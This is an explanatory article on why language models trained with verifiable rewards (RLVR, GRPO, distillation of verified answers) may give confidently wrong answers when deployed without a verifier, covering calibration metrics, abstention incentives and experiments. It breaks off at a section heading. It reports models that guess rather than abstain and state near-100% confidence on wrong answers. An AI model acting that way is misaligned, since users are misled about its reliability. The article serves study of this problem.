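# Confident errors in models trained with a verifier and deployed without one

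## What does a verifier do in training, and what is missing when the model is deployed?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers now train many such models with a verifier, an automatic procedure that accepts or rejects an answer. It may compare a number with an answer key, run a program against unit tests, or put a proof through a proof checker. The usual training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model when the verifier accepts its answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on open methods for refining language models after their first training on raw text, introduced the name. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach popular with its R1 model in early 2025. People who use the resulting models usually have no verifier and read the first answer that comes back. Researchers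 disagree about whether this training makes models confidently give wrong answers that a verifier would have rejected, partly because they define "confident", "rejected" and "hallucination" differently.

### One question, from training to use

A training question might be "What is the sum of the positive divisors of 36?", whose answer is 91. In RLVR, the policy (the model being trained, seen as a rule for producing an answer to an input) first writes several responses. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes 16 responses per question and 32 questions per training step. Four of the 16 responses might end in 91 and the other twelve in 55, the sum without 36 itself. For each response, the verifier reads the number from the place specified in the instructions, compares it with the answer key, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

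DeepSeek turned these scores into a training signal with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common RLVR algorithm that scores each answer against the others for the same question:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each response ending in 91 gets an advantage of +1.73 and each ending in 55 gets −0.58. The update then raises the probability of the accepted responses and lowers that of the rest, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model. This training works very well on questions of this kind. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest.

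The accuracy check covers only the final answer. A response that reaches 91 through two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward as a careful one. "I can't tell" gets the same zero as the wrong answer 55, so the model has an incentive to guess. If all sixteen responses pass, or all sixteen fail, the formula gives each an advantage of zero, and the question has no effect on the model in that round. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, notes that such groups are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes.

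Accepted answers can also be used to train another model, so a verifier can shape a model that has had no RLVR itself. DeepSeek sampled several responses per prompt from a partly trained R1, kept only the correct ones, and collected about 600,000 worked solutions. It added about 200,000 samples of other material, such as writing and factual questions, and trained smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families to imitate the whole set. In this procedure, called distillation of verified answers, the four responses ending in 91 would be kept and the twelve ending in 55 discarded. If none of the sixteen had passed, the question would have been left out. The student model gets no reward or rejection, and for reasoning problems it sees only working that reaches an accepted answer. DeepSeek gave these students no reinforcement learning, yet a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on AIME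 2024 after distillation, against 47.0% for a Qwen model of the same size after direct reinforcement learning.

When a user asks the deployed model for the sum of the positive divisors of 360, which is 1,170, the model writes one response and the user reads it. In this single-sample deployment, nothing checks the response against an answer key or compares it with the fifteen further attempts that training would have drawn. On AIME 2024, R1's single answers were right 79.8% of the time. With 64 attempts per problem, at least one was right on 90.0% of the problems, but a user benefits from that higher figure only with some way to pick out the right attempt. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer among many and needs no verifier, scored 86.7%.

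### Why nothing checks the answer in use

Gupta and Joshi sort the ordinary kinds of verifier into answer checkers, checkers that execute the response (unit tests, proof checkers), and language models that judge a response against a reference. All three need a trusted answer key or test prepared beforehand. *Tulu 3* trained on 29,946 prompts, about half of them mathematics problems with known answers and half instructions with a checking function for each constraint. A user's question to a deployed model comes with neither, since a user who had the answer would usually have no reason to ask.

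For code, the tests are missing at deployment. DeepSeek also lacked tests for some of its training problems, because the contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder do not publish theirs. For 7,655 problems from those sites, it had an older model write programs that generate test inputs, used known correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and selected the tests that known incorrect submissions failed. This method needs a collection of correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, which a programmer asking for a new function does not have. If the project has a good test suite, though, a coding agent can run it as a partial verifier.

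The time a check takes is another obstacle. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that long evaluation times kept them from applying large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering. A check that is too slow to use in training is presumably also too slow to run while a user waits for a reply.

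Other fields have no checkable answer. Guo and colleagues give writing as an example of a task where a dependable reward is hard to build. The usual substitute is a second language model that scores the response against a list of criteria, as in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). Such a judge could in principle run in deployment too, but it is a weaker check than a test suite. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, cites work on a "reliability cliff", a sharp fall in agreement with the truth once a reward is no longer mechanically checkable. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies an intermediate case, training with tests that can show that an answer is wrong but cannot certify that it is right.

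Mathematics also belongs to this group when the questions are new, because an open problem has no answer key. A proof checker can take the key's place if someone has written both the statement and the proof in formal language. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three of them within a day. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. The rate of withdrawal is low, but it reflects only the errors found within the first day.

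### Two senses of "rejected"

"Cases the verifier would have rejected" can refer to two different situations, and evidence about one does not carry over automatically to the other.

In the first case, the question has a right answer, so some response could have passed the verifier, but the model answers 55 instead of 91. The policy regularly produces such errors during training, and whenever another response in the group passes, the update makes the error less likely.

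In the second, no answer could pass, because the question is ill-posed or lacks information. "A train leaves Leeds at noon; when does it reach York?" has no answer without a speed or a timetable, and the useful reply is to point out that something is missing. Such questions seldom get into training sets, because the people who build them select questions with answer keys. If one did get in and the verifier correctly rejected every definite answer, the GRPO advantages would all be zero, and the correctness reward would not discourage any of those answers. A model's behavior on such questions after RLVR therefore mostly carries over from training on other questions.

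In real datasets, a question can lack the information needed to answer it and still be possible to pass. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, modified HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs, by deleting neither, one or both of those paragraphs in equal shares of the questions. With both gone, the text given to the model no longer supports an answer. But the verifier still used the original answer key, so a lucky guess or a fact remembered from earlier training earned full reward. Some problems in formal mathematics, by contrast, are impossible to pass. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five benchmarks that found, among other faults, statements that cannot be proved as written, and a sound proof checker will reject every attempt to prove them.

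A verifier can accept wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) divides accepted answers into correct ones and accepted errors, and Gupta and Joshi collect figures for mistakes in both directions. Rule-based checkers in mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer (precision of at least 0.99), but they reject 7% to 14% of correct ones, often because of notation. Unit tests err the other way, by accepting wrong programs. The original tests of MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, accepted 15.3% of one model's programs that a longer test suite rejected, although on inspection only about half of those programs were really wrong. Being wrong and being rejected are nearly the same thing for a plain numerical answer, but they can differ considerably for code.

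### Three measures of confidence

A confident error is a wrong answer that comes with high confidence, or with no sign of doubt. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, distinguish three ways to measure a model's confidence:

- **Stated confidence** is a number the model writes when the prompt asks for one, such as "95%".
- **Token probability** is the probability that the model's own computation assigned to the tokens it wrote.
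- **Agreement across samples** is the share of repeated attempts that end in the same answer.

These measures can differ for the same answer. A model that answers 55 to the divisor question might state 95% confidence, assign the token "55" a probability of 0.99, and give 55 in twelve of sixteen attempts, an agreement of 75%. Damani and colleagues point out that the token probability tends to be high because the model's reasoning has usually reached an answer before the model writes it, so the last step is close to copying. Token probabilities from different papers may not be comparable, because Ma and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all tokens in a response, while Damani and colleagues average over the answer tokens alone.

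A model can consistently repeat a wrong answer, as the twelve answers of 55 illustrate, so agreement among its answers doesn't establish that they are correct. The MIT Jameel Clinic, a centre for machine learning in health care, describes repeated prompting as a measure of self-confidence.

Of the three, stated confidence is the one an ordinary user can see, and a misleading number may do more harm than none. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, a plain-language account of the work by Damani and colleagues, argues that a model that says it is 95% sure but is right half the time is more dangerous than one that is simply wrong, because nothing prompts the user to seek a second opinion.

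### Calibration, and how to score it

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right at that confidence. If a model states 90% confidence on each of 100 answers and 70 are right, the gap is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this to answers with different confidence levels. The answers are sorted into groups of similar confidence (Damani and colleagues use ten), and the ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. A perfect score is zero. The 100 answers in the example have the same confidence and so fall into one group, which gives an ECE of 0.20.

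The Brier score is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, averaged over all answers. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and a lower score is better. In the example, each right answer scores 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, for an average of 0.25.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. At 0.5, confidence carries no information about which answers are right, and at 1, every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. A model that always reports 90% confidence scores 0.5 because every comparison is a tie.

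| 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 right, always states 90% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 70 right, always states 90% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70 right, always states 70% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 70 right, states 90% on those and 10% on the 30 wrong | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

From the first row to the second, accuracy rises from 50% to 70% and ECE halves, but the model's confidence is no better at separating wrong answers from right ones. The third row has a perfect ECE, yet its confidence is just as useless for finding errors. The fourth row has a worse ECE than the third, but it is the only one where confidence would help a user decide which answers to check.

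Damani and colleagues observed this when they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with RLVR on their modified HotpotQA. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model got more questions right. But AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50, which is chance level, so stated confidence no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score after training was also 0.37, equal to the share of wrong answers, which is what a model would score if it claimed 100% confidence every time.

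Ma and colleagues acknowledge that ECE can fall simply because accuracy improves, and they add a measure called positive calibration error, which counts only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy. This measure still has the problem shown in the table. A model that always reports 90% confidence is overconfident at both accuracy levels, so its positive calibration error also drops from 0.40 to 0.20 when accuracy rises from 50% to 70%. If a study reports ECE without accuracy and AUROC, readers cannot tell what changed.

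### Four things called hallucination

Damani and colleagues use "hallucinate" for any incorrect response. Elsewhere the word is narrower, or just different, and studies use it for at least four kinds of failure:

- a wrong fact, such as a false date in a biography;
- a wrong answer where the model could have declined, for example by saying "I don't know" (abstention);
- a definite answer to a question that has none, like the one about the train to York;
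- a call to a tool that does not exist, as when a model with access to a calculator and a calendar tries to use a web search.

Hallucination rates calculated with different denominators are not interchangeable, even on the same data. Suppose a model is asked 100 factual questions, gets 60 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 10. Dividing the wrong answers by all 100 questions gives a hallucination rate of 30%. Dividing them by the 40 questions it didn't get right gives 75%, which measures how often it answered wrongly when it could have declined. A second model that gets 80 right, gets 18 wrong and declines 2 has a lower rate on the first measure, at 18%, but a higher rate on the second, at 90%.

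## Why would training against a verifier teach a model to be confidently wrong?

Two proposed explanations are mostly arithmetic. If only right answers earn a reward, guessing has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know", and a problem the model never solves has no effect on its training. These explain fairly well why a trained model answers when it should decline. It is less clear why the model is also confident. Researchers have suggested that training concentrates probability on a few responses, that a normalization step in GRPO favors extreme predictions, and that the reasoning determines the answer before the model writes it down.

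### A guess earns more than "I don't know"

Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know." If a policy's best guess is right with probability p, guessing earns an average reward of p, so it is better than declining whenever p is above zero. Even a blind guess at a stranger's birthday, which is right about once in 365 tries, has a higher average reward than declining.

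Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They call a grader binary if it scores every response 0 or 1 and every abstention 0. Under binary grading, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. This is because every possible grader gives 1 to at least one response, so if the number of responses is finite, at least one of them has some chance of earning 1, while an abstention has none.

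The proof applies only when some response would earn 1. If a question has no valid answer and the verifier correctly rejects every definite answer, guessing and abstaining both earn 0, so the proof gives no reason to prefer either. The incentive to guess applies to questions the model could get right, such as the sum of the divisors of 36, but not to the question about the train with no timetable.

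A penalty for errors changes the sum. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold t, the penalty has to be

L = t ÷ (1 − t)

A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 needs 3, and a threshold of 0.9 needs 9. With a penalty of 3, a guess that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6 points on average, and one that is 75% likely to be right breaks even. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, a misprint that is corrected to 3 in the version *Nature* published in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).) Giving a reward of t for an abstention and 0 for an error creates the same incentive. Under GRPO the two schemes give identical advantages,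 because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation removes any difference in scale or offset.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web post on the same argument, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but a penalty of 0.05 points per error would reverse the order. With a penalty of 3, o4-mini would score −201 points per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −56, both below the zero a model would score by declining every question.

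Kalai and colleagues apply their argument mainly to benchmarks and to how developers choose between models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". In the *Nature* version, they also tested how a simple safeguard changes a model's scores. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. This lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. But the model's score with a one-point penalty for errors rose from 0.43 to 0.52, which implies that wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to about 9%.

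Stating the penalty in the prompt helped only to a degree. When the prompt offered credit for abstaining equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models tested (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) still guessed too often and scored below zero without the safeguard. But these finished products have been through many kinds of training, so the result does not isolate the effect of RLVR.

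Two papers on training with different rewards come closer to doing so. In *TruthRL* (2025), abstention quickly fell to nearly zero when abstentions and wrong answers earned the same reward, but stayed at a meaningful level when abstentions earned more than wrong answers and less than right ones. *KARL* (2026) also reports that a binary reward improved accuracy and eliminated abstention. The following advantages, calculated from the GRPO formula for groups of eight responses, show why.

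| Group of eight | Reward for right / "I don't know" / wrong | Advantage: right | Advantage: "I don't know" | Advantage: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right, 2 abstaining, 5 wrong | 1 / 0 / 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 1 right, 2 abstaining, 5 wrong | 1 / 0 / −1 | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 2 abstaining, 6 wrong | 1 / 0 / 0 | none in group | 0 | 0 |
| 2 abstaining, 6 wrong | 1 / 0 / −1 | none in group | +1.73 | −0.58 |

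With the binary reward, GRPO penalizes "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer whenever the group contains a right answer. If the group has no right answer, nothing encourages abstaining. The three-level reward does encourage abstaining in that case, but it can go too far. *KARL* found that groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions dominate what the policy learns about abstaining, and that the policy can collapse into abstaining. Once every response in a group is an abstention, the rewards are equal and learning stops.

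So there is good evidence that a binary reward trains a model not to abstain. That explains why the model answers, but not why it sounds certain. A verifier that compares only the final number with the answer key gives full reward to "91, though I may have missed a divisor", so the reward doesn't directly discourage this kind of hedging.

Nor does the verifier create the wrong answers in the first place. Kalai and colleagues trace them to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. They turn a pretrained model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and prove that

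error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when classifying) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures a weak form of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to make small. For birthdays the ratio is tiny, since each true date has 364 false ones beside it. And no classifier can recognize a birthday that was missing from its training text, so the error rate when classifying is high. In an idealized model of such arbitrary facts, they show that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can avoid these errors by learning to say "I don't know", which is the very behavior that a binary reward removes.

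### Problems the model never solves have no effect

If a policy solves a question with probability p and writes G responses, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, and GRPO then has nothing to compare. With a 2% success rate and eight responses, 0.98⁸ = 0.85, so 85% of the groups have no effect. Doubling the group size to sixteen lowers this to 72%. Over three passes through the training data with groups of eight, 62% of such questions would never produce a right answer.

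A hard question does affect training when the model finally samples a right answer. If one response in eight is right, it gets an advantage of +2.65, which reinforces it much more strongly than the +1 it would get if half the group were right. Given enough attempts, the policy can therefore slowly learn to answer hard but solvable questions.

When no response to a question can pass the verifier, more attempts don't help. This is because of the reward, not GRPO in particular. Every response earns 0, so no change to the policy can raise the average reward, and any method that estimates the gradient correctly will give an average estimate of zero. The only remaining influence on that question is the penalty for moving away from the reference copy, which pulls the policy back toward its old behavior. Some training runs, such as those of Ma and colleagues, set this penalty to zero.

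Distillation of verified answers discards failures more openly, and a formula for what the student imitates follows from the definition of the procedure. Write old(y | x) for the probability that the old policy gives response y to question x, and v(x, y) for the verifier's verdict, 1 for accept and 0 for reject. If the developer samples from the old policy and keeps only what the verifier accepts, the student's target is

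target(y | x) = old(y | x) × v(x, y) ÷ Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the acceptance rate, the total probability of all responses to x that the verifier accepts. In the divisor example Z is 0.25, and the target puts all its probability on responses that end in 91. If the old policy had two ways of reaching 91, with probabilities of 0.15 and 0.10, the target gives them 0.60 and 0.40. The filter keeps their ratio the same, even if one of them reaches 91 through faulty reasoning.

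A question with no accepted answer has a Z(x) of zero and therefore no target. A small Z(x) may matter just as much. If a question that the old policy gets right 2% of the time enters the training set, it appears as a solved problem with a definite answer. The training set omits the other 98% of attempts, including any "I don't know", so nothing in the example distinguishes the question from an easy one. The student gains if it learns the answer, but if it learns only that questions of this sort have definite answers, it will give one to the next such question, with perhaps a 2% chance of being right.

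The formula also suggests that a verifier can reduce hedging without checking for it. Suppose the old policy answers a question correctly a quarter of the time, and hedges in 20% of its right responses and 60% of its wrong ones. It then hedges half the time overall (0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 60%). The student imitates only the accepted responses, which hedge 20% of the time. This does no harm on that question, because the student now tends to get it right. But if the 20% rate carries over to problems that the student cannot solve, the student will sound surer than the old policy while being wrong. RLVR creates a similar pressure, because responses that hedge earn lower rewards on average. The rates in this example are invented, and the size of the effect in practice would need to be measured.

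The zero gradient and the filtered target are exact results, but they establish only that rejected problems contribute nothing to training. A model's behavior on those problems then depends on how it generalizes from the ones it solved, which theory does not settle. Every solved example ends in a definite answer, which should favor answering over abstaining. The same examples may also contain habits such as checking a calculation or rereading the question, which could make errors on unsolved problems rarer. *KARL* reports that the accuracy gains from a binary reward persisted on out-of-distribution tasks, but that abstention disappeared.

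### Probability gathers on a few responses

A policy can become more confident simply by writing the same thing more often. Ma and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this from RLVR. For a single question, the average reward is the total probability of the correct responses:

J = sum of π(y) over all correct responses y

where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes response y. Their proposition is that, without an extra term to reward variety, any policy that maximizes J puts all of its probability on one correct response. They conclude that overconfidence is a structural consequence of this kind of training.

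The proof doesn't support the word "any". J is a linear function of the probabilities, and a linear function over the set of all probability distributions reaches its maximum at a corner of that set, where one response has probability 1 and the rest have 0. This shows that a single-response optimum exists whenever some response is correct, but not that every optimum has this form. A policy that takes one route to 91 with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4 also has J = 1, the maximum. According to the paper's appendix, every distribution over correct responses achieves the same value, but the conclusion there covers only the corners.

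There is a better reason to expect some concentration, which comes from the path that training takes. Consider a simplified policy with a separate adjustable score for every response, where a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. A small step of gradient ascent on J changes the score of response y in proportion to

π(y) × (R(y) − J)

where R(y) is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Take the two routes to 91 again, with probabilities of 0.15 and 0.10, so that J = 0.25. The score of the more common route rises by 0.1125 units and that of the less common one by 0.075. The favorite gets the larger push, and its lead keeps growing until J reaches 1. Filtered imitation lacks this effect, because its target keeps the two routes in their original ratio. A real network has no separate score for each response, so the calculation gives only a tendency.

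A policy that answers 91 with probability 1 when asked for the sum of the divisors of 36 is right and perfectly calibrated on that question. Ma and colleagues argue that this concentration can lead to confident errors on nearby questions, because a small change in the input changes the policy's probabilities only slightly but can change the right answer completely. If the question now asks for the sum of the divisors of 36 "excluding 36 itself", the right answer is 55, but a policy that has concentrated on 91 may still give 91 with near certainty.

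This could well happen, but the argument leaves open how different a new question must be before the model stops favoring the old answer. It would also apply to any model that is very confident on its training questions, including one trained only to imitate an answer key. The argument therefore needs evidence that RLVR makes the problem worse. Ma and colleagues do report that average confidence rose during GRPO training, which is part of the evidence on calibration.

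In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with ordinary RLVR and measured how much its answers varied when they drew a set of independent answers to each question. On a version of HotpotQA with supporting paragraphs removed, where the text often leaves the answer open, diversity within a set was 0.59 on a scale where 1 means that all the answers differ. A single answer was right only 19% of the time, so the model often repeated itself on questions that it was mostly getting wrong. Diversity was 0.62 on DDXPlus, a medical data set in which several diagnoses can fit a patient. A model trained to list several answers in one response had a diversity of 1.00 on both data sets. Its first answer was equally accurate on HotpotQA (19%) but less accurate on DDXPlus (42% against 50%).

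These numbers fit the idea that RLVR narrows a model's answers, but the comparison is not a clean test of it. The multi-answer model was rewarded partly for making its answers distinct, so we would expect it to score near 1.00. A more direct test would compare independent answers from the same model before and after ordinary RLVR.

### GRPO's division by the standard deviation

The last step in the GRPO formula divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed that this step can produce overconfidence on its own, even when the reward favors calibrated predictions.

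The task was to predict the probability of a yes-or-no event whose outcome depends partly on chance. The model writes a probability q, and the reward is log q if the event happens and log(1 − q) if it doesn't. Averaged over many trials, this reward is highest when q equals the true probability p, so a model that maximized it would be calibrated.

GRPO scores all the predictions in a group against the same observed outcome. Let r₁ be the reward for a prediction when the event happens, μ₁ the policy's average reward in that case and σ₁ the typical standard deviation within a group. Let r₀, μ₀ and σ₀ be the same quantities when the event does not happen. The true advantage of a prediction is

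p(r₁ − μ₁) + (1 − p)(r₀ − μ₀)

For large groups, the expected GRPO advantage is approximately

p(r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p)(r₀ − μ₀)/σ₀

The two differ in direction as well as size, because σ₁ and σ₀ are usually unequal. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the policy's predictions cluster around 0.7 with a small spread s. Near that point, raising q increases log q at a rate of 1/0.7 and lowers log(1 − q) at a rate of 1/0.3. Under the true advantage the two effects cancel:

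0.7 × (1/0.7) − 0.3 × (1/0.3) = 0

The policy has no reason to move, which is correct. But the rewards in a group spread out in proportion to the same rates, so σ₁ is about s/0.7 and σ₀ about s/0.3. Dividing by them removes the rates and leaves

(0.7 − 0.3)/s = 0.4/s

This is positive, so GRPO pushes the prediction up from a value that was already right. More generally, the push is (2p − 1)/s wherever the predictions cluster, as long as their spread is small. It is upward for events with a probability above one half and downward for those below, and it stops only at the highest or lowest probability the model can write. The log reward normally penalizes a prediction of 0.99 severely when the event doesn't happen, but the division cancels that extra severity. The same calculation with a Brier-score reward gives the same push, and Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias when they simulated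 that case.

They first tested the effect on 10,000 synthetic questions in 20 categories, each with a different true probability. They then trained Qwen3-4B on results from a large gene-perturbation experiment, in which researchers had reduced the activity of individual genes in human cells. The model had to predict whether a given gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in other genes. They also tested PPO and RLOO, two other reinforcement learning algorithms that do not divide by the standard deviation. PPO compares each reward with a learned estimate, and RLOO compares it with the average reward of the other responses.

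| Algorithm | ECE, synthetic | AUROC, synthetic | ECE, genes | AUROC, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

AUROC here measures how well the predicted probabilities separate events that happened from events that did not. Accuracy was nearly the same for all four, at 75% on the synthetic data and 67% to 68% on the gene data, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. On the synthetic data, GRPO drove its predictions to the limits of 0.01 and 0.99, as the calculation predicts. The size of the error also fits, because the true probabilities were drawn evenly between 0 and 1, so those above one half average about 0.75, which is 0.24 below 0.99.

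The synthetic experiment is convincing because removing one term made the overconfidence disappear. A small caveat to the gene experiment is that an earlier GRPO checkpoint might have looked less extreme. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated the other three algorithms at the checkpoint with the best validation reward. They took the GRPO model from the same late point in training to see where it would end up, even though its validation reward had begun to fall early.

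A larger limit is that the model was predicting the probabilities of chance outcomes, not answering questions. The bias arises because the standard deviation depends on how the chance event turned out. A mathematics problem has one fixed answer, and dividing by the standard deviation of a group's binary rewards multiplies every advantage in the group by the same positive number. That scaling cannot turn a push toward the right answer into a push toward a wrong one. It does change how much weight easy and hard questions receive, which Bereket and Leskovec say other researchers had already criticized. The study is therefore strong evidence about models trained with GRPO to forecast uncertain events, but weak evidence about why a model would be sure of a wrong answer to a divisor problem.

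### The reasoning settles the answer first

Damani and colleagues explained that token probabilities are high because the reasoning has usually already reached an answer. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested this explanation in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, using three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and a content-moderation set in which the model labels a text "Safe" or "Unsafe". They measured confidence as the probability of the single token that states the decision.

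They first tested the models before any RLVR, sampling 64 responses per question. In 94.6% to 99.9% of responses, depending on the model and task, the model gave the decision token a probability above 0.99. Both right and wrong decisions had probabilities this high.

They then took cases where a model had chosen one label with near certainty and replaced its reasoning with reasoning it had written for a different question, which led to a different label. The model changed its decision to match the inserted text in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new decision token again had a probability close to 1. If the model had weighed the original question independently at that last step, it should have shown some doubt, since the inserted reasoning was about something else. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that the final token restates the conclusion of the reasoning and carries no information about whether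 that conclusion is right.

They use this to explain why RLVR does not fix the problem. Reinforcement learning can only increase the frequency of things the model already sometimes does, and these models almost never produced a decision token with moderate probability. The binary reward is also the same whether the model gave the right label a probability of 0.6 or 0.99, so even a model that varied its confidence widely would get no reward for matching it to its accuracy.

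Of the explanations for high confidence, this one has the most direct experimental support, but it hardly shows that the verifier teaches overconfidence, because the models already produced near-certain tokens before the study's RLVR began. They could also already reason at length before answering, so their earlier training may have created the habit, but the experiment does not show at what stage. The study covers only one family of fairly small models and tasks with a short list of possible answers. Yaldiz and colleagues leave longer, open-ended answers to future work.

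The doubt has not necessarily vanished from the model. The overall probability of an answer is an average over all the lines of reasoning that the model might have written:

P(answer) = sum over reasoning texts of P(reasoning) × P(answer | reasoning)

The swap experiment shows that the last factor is close to 0 or 1, but the first factor, the choice of reasoning, can still be uncertain. In the divisor example, the model's sixteen responses split between 55 and 91, which shows that it is unsure. But a user who receives only one response sees a single line of reasoning and an answer that follows from it.

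## Does training against a verifier make stated confidence less accurate?

Small models that reason briefly are already overconfident before RLVR, which then raises their confidence to nearly 100%, whether their answers are right or wrong. Larger models that reason at length often state their confidence more accurately than ordinary chat models do, and RLVR itself seems to do little harm to that accuracy. The published results look more contradictory than they are because ECE depends on a model's accuracy as well as its confidence.

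### One model before and after RLVR

Damani and colleagues ran the most complete experiment. They started with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been tuned for conversation, and trained one copy on 20,000 questions from their modified HotpotQA and another on 15,000 problems with numerical answers from Big-Math, a mathematics collection. The RLVR reward was the usual binary one, plus a reward for following the required format. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the bias that Bereket and Leskovec found cannot explain the results.

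They tested the HotpotQA model on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both supporting paragraphs present, and on six sets of other questions: two of general knowledge, two of mathematics, one of science and one of common sense. They tested the Big-Math model on three mathematics sets and five others. The comparison arms fall into three groups:

- **The base model and the RLVR model**, each giving a stated confidence.
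- **Other ways of getting a confidence from the RLVR model.** One was the average probability of the tokens in its answer. Another was a separate classifier, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to predict whether the RLVR model's response was right, in two versions with different training losses. The last was a linear probe, a much simpler predictor that uses the RLVR model's internal activations.
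- **RLCR**, their own method, which adds a Brier-score penalty to the reward and so trains the model to state a confidence. In the mathematics experiment, a second version first imitated 500 examples that included analyses of uncertainty.

| ECE / AUROC | HotpotQA | Six other sets | Mathematics | Five other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, stated | 0.53 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.54 | 0.39 / 0.56 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
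| RLVR, stated | 0.37 / 0.50 | 0.46 / 0.50 | 0.26 / 0.47 | 0.49 / 0.52 |
| RLVR, token probability | 0.36 / 0.72 | 0.42 / 0.60 | 0.26 / 0.52 | 0.43 / 0.52 |
| RLVR + classifier (log loss) | 0.07 / 0.66 | 0.24 / 0.58 | 0.10 / 0.78 | 0.33 / 0.55 |
| RLVR + classifier (Brier loss) | 0.09 / 0.65 | 0.33 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.78 | 0.27 / 0.57 |
| RLVR + linear probe | 0.10 / 0.55 | 0.38 / 0.53 | 0.13 / 0.65 | 0.30 / 0.53 |
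| RLCR, stated | 0.03 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.68 | 0.10 / 0.67 | 0.25 / 0.60 |
| Imitation, then RLCR | not run | not run | 0.08 / 0.78 | 0.18 / 0.66 |

The RLVR model never had to state its confidence during training, so Damani and colleagues let it finish its answer, appended the start of a sentence about its confidence, and had it fill in the number. The number was nearly always close to 100. One test question was who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The base model answered Lisa Levin with 95% confidence, and the RLVR model answered Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. Both were wrong, as the winner was Annick Bricaud.

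### Why ECE fell on one test and rose on the other

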